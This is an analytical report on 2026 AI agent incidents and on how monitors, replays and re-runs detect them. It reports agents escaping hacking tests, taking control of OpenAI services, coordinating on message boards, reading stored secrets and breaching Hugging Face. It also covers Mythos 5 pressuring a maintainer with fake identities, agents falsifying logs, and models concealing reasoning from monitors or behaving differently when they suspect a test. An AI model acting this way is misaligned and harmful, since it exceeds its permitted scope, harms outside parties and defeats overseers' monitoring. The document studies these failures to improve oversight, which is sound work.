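| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's systems | Staff stopped the tests | The intrusion had ended six days earlier |

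People saw the behaviour themselves in May, so that warning did not depend on a monitor. OpenAI has not explained what the team did with the information. In its technical report, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should" instead of "could".

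The 27 June alert is the clearest case of people reading an alert and not acting on it. Agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service the day before. The security tool flagged the activity, and investigators correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. A better monitor would not have changed the outcome, since the staff already had the right diagnosis. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, but the staff may have thought that suspicious network activity was normal in a hacking test. The agents kept their access for another week.

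OpenAI learned how serious the problem was when heavy use by the agents made the package service fail late on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes the internal investigation that followed, which found that agents had compromised the service. Staff took the service offline, removed the shared credential that agents had used, blocked the known flaw and started a fresh copy. This also erased the message board.

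Responders had repaired the software, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to look for a way around them. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had found the board on 27 June, so the company had the information, but it had not reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests. The rebuilt service went online early on 6 July. Less than 48 hours later, agents had reached the internet again, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

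In between, OpenAI's defences blocked some attempts without any reported follow-up. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. On 9 July, network controls stopped an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its test environment, but the agent then found another way out. As in CISA's exercises, an attacker remains free to try again when nobody investigates a blocked attempt.

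From 8 July, the attack would probably have been easiest to notice in the agents' reasoning. One agent called what it saw on the board "clearly infrastructure hacking" and decided not to take part. Others recognised that they were going beyond their task and joined in anyway. Within three hours of its first message, the main board had 53 agents and 1,188 messages. OpenAI already had monitors that read reasoning, mainly for its internal coding agents, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The agents' records existed, so the failure was in monitoring coverage rather than logging.

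For OpenAI, the break-in at Hugging Face was therefore a silent failure.

### The alert of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests linked to the package service, and the investigation that followed led the company to the Hugging Face intrusion. The alert concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, so it was not a late detection of the intrusion. OpenAI states that the attacks on its own systems did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended on 13 July. Some of the activity on 19 July came from a different model in a separate test, using material that the earlier agents had left behind.

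This alert would not have come if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July. The case is evidence that the tool can detect attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the tool could detect agents attacking someone else.

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its incident and Hugging Face's were the same. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service, so they might eventually have identified the source without OpenAI's help.

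Even on 19 July, the response was slower than the agents. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. By then, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, taken over an underlying machine and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. Those credentials might let someone interfere with the tool, though OpenAI does not report that the agents did so.

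### Reuters's account of the delay

The public first learned about the delay from anonymous sources. A month before OpenAI's technical report, Reuters reported in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) that OpenAI did not notice the attack until Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI. Reuters also reported that at least a week passed between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI realising it was responsible. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

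OpenAI's own chronology supports the main claim and makes the delay look longer. Reuters counted from about 9 July. OpenAI made the link on 20 July, nine days after data was first stolen from Hugging Face's servers, 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet, 23 days after the alert that staff investigated in June, and about 55 days after the first observation in May. The first two figures are how long OpenAI was unaware of the attack, and the other two are how long it had evidence that its agents were getting around their restrictions.

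Reuters reported that the two companies first communicated about the attack on or around 20 July, while OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Both may be right, because OpenAI made the earlier enquiry as a customer worried about its own data. Reuters could not establish why OpenAI's staff had searched their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but OpenAI says the alert prompted the search.

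One of Reuters's sources said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of the models. OpenAI's technical report does not address this. If true, it would be important, because a monitor's flag rate is irrelevant if the agent can switch the monitor off. But the claim comes from a single anonymous source, and Reuters could not link those cases to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

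### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the same attack without access to the agents' reasoning. It uses a language model to sort through security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. No single event was conclusive. The company later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, most of which had led nowhere.

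It is unclear how long Hugging Face took to detect the intrusion. The first confirmed theft of data from its servers was at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the last action the company recovered was on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports instead that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday. Detection on Monday would mean that the flag came late and the response was quick, while detection on Saturday would mean that the flag came early and the response took the whole weekend.

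As one of the repairs, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This fits the second version better because it suggests that weekend alerts had previously waited.

The attack may also have declined partly through luck rather than detection at either company. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They could not establish why, but suspected that an outside process had ended the runs.

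### OpenAI's replay of the attack

After the incident, OpenAI replayed stored records of it through auto-review, a monitor offered to customers of its coding agent Codex. Auto-review has a second model check any action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out. Auto-review can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

OpenAI describes the result with varying confidence. It states in a heading of its technical report that its production guardrails detect the incident as unsafe. It reports in one passage that auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions, and in another describes "preliminary experiments" in which auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI gives few of the details needed to judge these claims.

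| What a reader would need | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Number of records tested | "A set" |
| How OpenAI chose them | Nothing |
| How it decided which actions were dangerous | Nothing |
| Share of dangerous actions flagged | "Most" in each record |
| Share of harmless actions flagged | Nothing |
| Time of the first flag | Nothing |

"Most" could mean 51% or 99% of the records, and the strength of the evidence also depends on how many OpenAI tested. If it tested five and auto-review flagged dangerous actions in all of them, the true share of records it would flag could still be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence). If it tested 1,300, about the number that Wijk and colleagues studied, and auto-review flagged them all, the true share would be above 99%. Both estimates assume that the records are independent, which they may not be, because the agents were copying one another's methods.

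The most serious gap is the missing false alarm rate. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so a monitor that looks for dangerous actions may flag agents that are doing what OpenAI asked. OpenAI similarly says that the filters that keep customers from using its models for hacking would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. Those filters would probably also have flagged many agents that never left the test.

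A rough calculation shows how much the monitor's false-positive rate matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose 30,000 behaved properly and 1,200 used the message board, and a weak monitor flags only 10% of those 1,200, or 120 runs. If it also flags 1% of the harmless runs, it adds 300 false flags, and a reviewer who opens ten flags at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one real case. If it flags 20% of the harmless runs because hacking is part of the task, it adds 6,000 false flags, and the reviewer's chance falls to 18%. With so many agents misbehaving at once, even a poor monitor would have flagged some of them, but whether anyone would have found those flags depends on the false-positive rate, which OpenAI did not report.

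OpenAI's second retrospective claim is more useful because it includes a time. The company says its current reasoning monitor would have detected the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents had returned to the internet about three days before the breach, so the page would have come between one and about three days ahead. The agents' candid reasoning makes the claim plausible. But OpenAI has not said which activity would have triggered the page, or how many other pages the monitor would have sent that week.

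Outsiders have done little to check either claim. Wijk and colleagues' remit did not include the effectiveness of safeguards, though they thought it likely that OpenAI's hacking filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings of OpenAI's investigation, but OpenAI does not say whether those findings included the replay.

### Coverage, response and hindsight

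Even complete figures would leave the most important questions unanswered, because a replay starts by giving the monitor the record. In July the monitors were not running on these tests, so their flag rate made no difference.

OpenAI had a reason to leave auto-review off, since a monitor that blocks actions would interfere with a test of what the model can do. But a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person would leave the results unchanged, so OpenAI could probably have used one during the test. OpenAI explained that it had focused this kind of monitoring on internal coding and not on research.

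A replay also cannot show how the on-call staff would have responded to a flag. The best evidence is how they handled the June alert, when they decided that the activity was normal for a hacking test. They might have decided the same thing again, or they might have reacted differently to a monitor that quoted an agent's plan to attack another company.

Hindsight affects the test itself. OpenAI writes that it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It does not make clear how much of this went into the monitor behind the claim about paging. Suppose the lender in the earlier examples writes a rule that flags the address to which its agent sent a customer's file, then replays that email. The rule will flag the email, but the lender will have learned almost nothing about whether its monitoring would catch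 a file sent to a different address.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by replaying the attack through the monitor as it stood on 7 July, before anyone knew what to look for. It could also tune the current monitor on the July records alone and test it on the May and June records. The earlier agents came from different training runs and tests, so detecting them would be better evidence that the monitor recognises more than one incident.

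The records are also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained tool calls that agents had falsified, though only in small and obvious experiments. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding unless they and OpenAI were describing different logs. Small gaps would hardly change the result of this replay, but an agent that could falsify its record more thoroughly would defeat both the monitor and any later replay.

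Finally, a stored record can't show how the agents would have reacted if auto-review had blocked their first attempt to get out, so finding out requires a re-run. They would probably have tried something else, as they did after OpenAI rebuilt the package service.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has promised changes to most of the stages that failed. As of 26 August, it required reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. This would cover a repeat of the July tests, but might not cover a repeat of the May training runs that produced the first warnings, because a model partway through training may still be below the capability threshold.

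The monitors now automatically alert researchers and security engineers, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that one of these alerts is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI says people still have to decide whether to pause the work. It is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and it calls fully automatic shutdown for severe problems an "end goal". CyberScoop's report that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically is stronger than OpenAI's wording.

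With thirty minutes for the notification and thirty for the decision, the rule would have paused the tests by 13:03 on 19 July, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that the rule covers alerts from the security tool as well as from the reasoning monitors, and that staff would have known which tests to stop. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt tests across the company, which suggests that doing so was difficult in July.

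It is less certain whether the new rule would have changed the June decision. Staff must now justify letting a run continue, rather than justify pausing it. The activity they investigated on 27 June was real, so a strict reading of the rule would not have counted the alert as a false positive and would have required them to pause the run. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and someone who considers network scanning normal in a hacking test might still call the alert false. OpenAI is therefore also listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and defining who may stop a run or approve its restart. Speed was not the problem in June, so these definitions might have helped more than a faster alert.

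The METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October, describes the system as it stood on 21 July, so it does not test the new rules. OpenAI also plans automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. Their results would be better evidence than the replay, particularly if OpenAI sent some test alerts to on-call staff without warning and published how often and how quickly staff paused the run. It would also need to publish how many times staff were paged for false alarms.

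## The UK AI Security Institute incident and what a re-run can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. This was eight days after OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated its incident partly by replaying stored records through a monitor. AISI instead re-created the situation from its test in simulation and let the agent act again.

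AISI's test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

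In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people install. It proposed a change to a public code project on GitHub and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this attack. During that time, an outside user tested the suspicious code in an isolated environment and posted a public warning. The outsider probably noticed the attack before AISI did, because the agent had time to dispute the warning, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of its own first alert.

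AISI's alert came on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had ended all the runs within the hour, whereas OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests on 19 July.

The alert was partly luck, because AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor rather than the attack itself. The agent was using Tor, an anonymity network, to get around some restrictions on GitHub. Without those restrictions, the agent might not have used Tor, and AISI might have learned of the attack from GitHub or the maintainer.

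### Permitted and forbidden actions look alike

AISI had no live monitoring designed for this test. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Live monitoring is also difficult because, as in OpenAI's hacking test, permitted and forbidden actions look alike. The agent's job includes scanning machines and stealing passwords within the test range, but doing the same to a machine outside the range is an attack on a third party.

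A monitor that flagged every run with signs of hacking would probably have flagged nearly all 122, although 112 of them stayed within bounds. Judging each action separately would still produce too many false flags. If each run had 1,000 actions and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 1,220 false flags and at most 19 true ones. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about five weeks, but a live monitor is only useful if someone can respond within minutes.

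A rule about destinations would work better than one about techniques. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, so downloads were normal, but opening an account or sending a message on a site outside the range was not. If one harmless action in 10,000 triggered such a rule, there would be about 12 false flags, which staff could check as they arrived.

A monitor can enforce a boundary only if someone has defined it. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. A monitor that relied on the same prompt would have had no clear limit to enforce.

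UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had added real-time monitoring and tighter network controls and could resume most of its evaluations.

### The October re-runs

Later that month, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduced a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*.

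Their first experiment began in the middle of the original attack. When the record of a task gets too long for a model to read in full, the agent's software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words, such as "persona" for the maintainer, with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

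The task, the rest of the summary and the starting point stayed the same. The model then chose its own actions for up to 50 turns. A second model made up realistic results for the first model's tool calls, so none of its actions reached the internet.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, counting preparation of a further step as continuing. The researchers also directly questioned separate copies of the model. After about four additions, the copies answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

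Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs where the attack continued included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that searched an agent's reasoning only for this would miss 43% to 89% of those attacks.

The second experiment used 100 invented hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers ran each challenge two to five times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The tool results were fabricated, and the researchers also checked whether the model had said so in its reasoning.

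| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

The new challenges started from a point where the intended route had already failed, which makes a model more likely to try other routes. The 60% for Mythos 5 is therefore not an estimate of how often it would attack in an ordinary hacking test. In July, it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of its runs, and most of those actions were part of one line of attack.

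A low attack rate also needs careful interpretation. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with a higher limit. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble setting up an account, so it might attack in an environment where those obstacles are smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

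### When the agent suspects a test

An agent's suspicions can distort a re-run in either direction. The agent may attack more freely if it believes the internet it sees is fake, since nobody would get hurt, or behave better than usual if it believes someone is testing its conduct.

In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which examines how a model behaves rather than what it can do. This happened much more often with newer Claude models, which also rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's newer models have become safer or have become better at recognising tests.

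A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. When the researchers later asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment test. The question may have prompted the idea, but given the gap between 2% and 45%, reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one.

The problem is worse for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore not reflect what it would do on the real internet, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the first experiment. They still argue that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because models have said the same while attacking real systems.

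The results of a re-run also depend on its design. Anthropic built its own simulation, based on a separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's challenges, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. Mythos 5 behaved worst in both simulations, so re-runs may be more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often an attack will happen.

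### Incidents found in old logs

Anthropic found that incident by searching old logs. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. In August, it found a fourth, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. AISI has also searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts for behaviour it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

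Stored logs let a company test its monitoring after an incident, though they can't make up for a late response. Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught them reliably. Its new offline monitors, which read the agent's reasoning, caught all but the Mythos 5 incident. In that incident, the agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

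Anthropic also re-ran parts of the incidents. In the original run, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of that run, it kept attacking in most runs. Anyone who read only the original record would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

### Choosing between a replay and a re-run

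A replay isolates the effect of a change in monitoring. It is safe and takes few resources because no agent acts. But, like OpenAI's replay, it can't show what an agent would do after a new control blocked it. AISI's agent, for example, responded to restrictions on GitHub by switching to Tor.

A re-run can show such reactions, but the attack may not happen again. If an attack occurs in one in 43 runs, a tester needs 128 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AISI avoided this problem by starting its first experiment just before the harmful step. This produced plenty of attacks to study, but the experiment could measure only what the model does once it reaches that point, not how often it gets there.

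If only the monitoring has changed since the attack, a replay is better than a re-run. If the change could affect what the agent does or what the system records, the tester needs a re-run.

| What has changed | How to repeat the attack |
|---|---|
| A rule, monitor, threshold or filter | Replay |
| Reviewers or their instructions | Replay into the live review queue without telling the reviewers |
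| The details that the system records | Re-run, because the old record lacks the new details |
| The agent's model, instructions or tools | Re-run |
| A control that blocks actions | Replay up to the first block, then re-run from there |
| Both the agent and the monitor | Re-run, then pass old and new records through both monitors |

The last case is common, because companies often update several things at once. Suppose the lender in the earlier examples replaces both its agent's model and its monitor. It then tries the same hidden instruction 100 times on the old agent and 100 times on the new one. The old agent sends out a customer's file 80 times, and the new one 10 times.

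| | Flags among the old agent's 80 attacks | Flags among the new agent's 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 40 | 2 |
| New monitor | 72 | 5 |

The new monitor would flag 90% of the old attacks if they were replayed. But it flags only half of the attacks that succeed against the current agent, perhaps because they are less obvious. The lender is still much safer than before, since unflagged attacks per 100 attempts have fallen from 40 to 5. The re-run produced only ten new attacks, though, so the true flag rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and the lender should do more re-runs before relying on it.

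### Stored attacks as regression tests

A regression test repeats an old check after each change to confirm that what used to work still does. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) argues that red teaming is often episodic unless testers turn what they learn into reusable tests. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which develops a tool for this purpose, but the argument applies to any tool.

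The lender could start a regression test with the stored record of its agent's misdirected email. The record should contain everything the monitor would have received at the time, along with the correct result, such as a flag on the email and an alert to a reviewer. The lender should also store records of similar but harmless actions, such as emailing the right file to the right customer. Without them, an update that made the monitor flag every email would pass the test.

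The lender can then replay the whole set after each change to a rule, filter, threshold or monitor. It should also replay it on a schedule, because suppliers may update a model and colleagues may change a setting without telling the security team. At least some replays should go through the live system. CISA's 2024 advisory describes a case where the alert for a new administrator account was switched off, which a test on a separate copy of the monitoring could have missed.

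A monitor based on a language model may give different verdicts on the same record. Suppose it has a 90% chance of flagging each of ten stored attacks. It will miss at least one in about 65% of test rounds, even if nothing has changed, and staff may soon learn to ignore the failures. If the monitor instead reads each record 20 times, the lender should expect about 180 flags out of 200. A drop to 160 would be a clear sign that something had changed.

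The choice of attacks for the set matters too. Bousetouane cautions that logs may under-represent rare but critical risks. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful synthetic attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them. A good set should therefore include attacks from several sources, with some withheld from the people who tune the monitor.

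Whenever the lender changes the agent's model, it should also re-run the situations behind its stored attacks and add any new successful attacks to the set. It should keep the old attacks, since a later change could bring the old behaviour back.

Companies can also test their monitors by replaying attacks that other companies have recorded. For example, Anthropic has published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack on the software repository. The transcript may become less useful as a test over time, because developers may train later models on it. A monitor built on one of those models could recognise this attack without being any better at spotting new ones.

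## OpenAI's tests of whether training makes agents harder to monitor

A replay can't show whether an agent has become harder to monitor, because the stored records come from an older agent. A newer agent might do the same harmful things but leave less evidence in its logs.

An agent can learn to avoid a monitor only if the monitor's verdicts affect which behaviour the developer rewards, which version of the model it keeps, or what the model reads. Suppose the lender in the earlier examples has a monitor that flags misdirected emails. If only the lender's reviewers see the flags, the flags can't change the model. If the lender also sends them to the company that supplies the model, and that company trains the next version to cause fewer flags, the new version may do so by misdirecting fewer emails or by misdirecting them in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

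*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their tools didn't work. Some had received rewards after doing so, and rewards can teach behaviour that nobody intended.

### Reward, selection and information

A developer can include a monitor's verdict in the reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving.

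Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model to pass the visible tests on programming tasks while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The version they selected for doing this well cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats. Because of that selection, the figures show that such concealment is possible but not how typical it is.

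They then tried to repair the model without using any monitor's verdict. The extra training rewarded the model when its reasoning made its answer more likely than other reasoning written for the same prompt did. The idea comes from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which argues that monitoring can work only if the reasoning carries information about the answer that the prompt lacks. Cheating fell to 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor flagged 37.4% of those cases, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. Unflagged cheats fell from about 85 per 100 attempts to about 17.

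Companies have also scored reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that some of OpenAI's graders (models that score training attempts) had access to the reasoning of the model being trained. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos and two other models. OpenAI concluded that its mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, and Redwood mostly agreed.

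Choosing which model to release can favour hidden misbehaviour even if the monitor's verdicts aren't used in the training reward. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on a million tasks each and releases the one with fewer flags. Version A misbehaves 100 times, and the monitor flags 60 of those cases. Version B misbehaves 150 times, and the monitor flags 30, so the company releases version B even though it misbehaves more often.

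A comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret counts of monitor flags. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 past coding tasks in simulation. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but it also found that Astra is harder to monitor. If the monitor was 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI doesn't report how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in these tasks.

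Astra also did better than Sol in a test by Apollo Research that doesn't depend on flags. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo gave Astra's low rate little weight, partly because Astra often mentioned that it was being tested.

A model can learn about a monitor from its training data. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment in which documents first taught a model to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents then described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and the threat of shutdown if it detected concealment. The documents gave no examples of hidden reasoning. The model then denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations that involved one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. The same repair method reduced denials to 24.5% and raised the share the monitor caught to 93.1%. The original model almost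 never denied a defect, so it provides no useful catch rate for comparison.

A model can also read about a monitor during a task. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and, in some runs, mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack in the runs that didn't mention it and substantially fewer in the runs that did, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every successful attack. This difference arose without any training between runs, so the lender should keep its detection rules out of any material its agent can read.

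### The three kinds of test

OpenAI published its method for measuring such changes in December 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. This depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an honest account in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. The agent's reasoning doesn't have to fully explain how it reached its answer, as long as it contains what the monitor needs.

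OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Each evaluation compares the monitor's verdict with a known answer, which Guan and colleagues obtain in three ways.

Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt. A model might answer a multiple-choice question many times without a hint, then many times with a note that a professor favours answer D. If it picks D much more often with the note, the note must have influenced some of those answers, and the monitor should find signs of that influence. More realistic versions add a patient's self-diagnosis to a medical case, or the user's opinion to a moral dispute.

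Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One problem is to find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid methods. A model that gives the right answer almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should be able to find that method in the model's reasoning.

Outcome-property tests use tasks whose results show what the agent did. If a coding task is impossible but the agent's code passes the checks, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this. These tests are the closest to red-team findings, and some ask an agent to carry out sabotage alongside its normal work.

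In all three kinds, the researchers vary whether the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything.

### The metric

Guan and colleagues call their score g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag, or 1 minus the false alarm rate. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

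Accuracy would be misleading because it depends on how often the agent cheats. Suppose a monitor catches half of all cheating runs and never flags an honest one. If the agent cheats in 40 of 100 runs, the monitor classifies 80 correctly. If the next version of the agent cheats in 4 of 100, the monitor classifies 98 correctly, though it is no better at catching cheating. Its g-mean² is 0.50 in both cases.

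The score is less useful for planning reviewers' work. A monitor that catches 72% of cheats with no false alarms scores 0.72, the same as the monitor in the first example, which would produce 100,000 false flags per million honest runs.

Intervention tests need a modified formula. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the target is counterfactual, since the tester wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Nobody can tell this for a single answer, but the tester can calculate the smallest share of answers that the hint must have caused:

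- R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁
- adjusted true positive rate = share of hinted answers flagged ÷ R, up to a maximum of 1
- g-mean² = adjusted true positive rate × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

Here p₁ is how often the model picks the hinted answer when it sees the hint, and p₀ is how often it does so without the hint. TNR₁ is the true negative rate for runs in which the model saw the hint but chose another answer, and TNR₀ is the rate for runs without a hint.

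In an example from the paper, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, so R is 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 0.71. If a monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, its adjusted true positive rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or 0.85. If its true negative rates are 0.90 and 0.95, which average 0.925, its g-mean² is 0.85 × 0.925, or 0.79.

The adjustment is generous to the monitor. In this example, the model followed the hint in 94% of its hinted answers, but a monitor that flagged only 71% of hinted answers would get the maximum score for catching this behavior. Process tests are also lenient, because they have no reliable harmless cases and Guan and colleagues therefore set the true negative rate to 1.

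### The 2025 results

Guan and colleagues tested four OpenAI models: GPT-5 Thinking, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. They also ran the tests that need no tools on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. GPT-5 Thinking was usually the monitor. OpenAI's models tended to score higher, though that may only be because an OpenAI monitor can follow their reasoning more easily.

Most of the models were fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned at length. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the actions. One exception was a set of tasks with missing information or broken tools, where the monitor missed real cases. An agent misbehaves on these tasks simply by claiming to have finished, which takes little reasoning.

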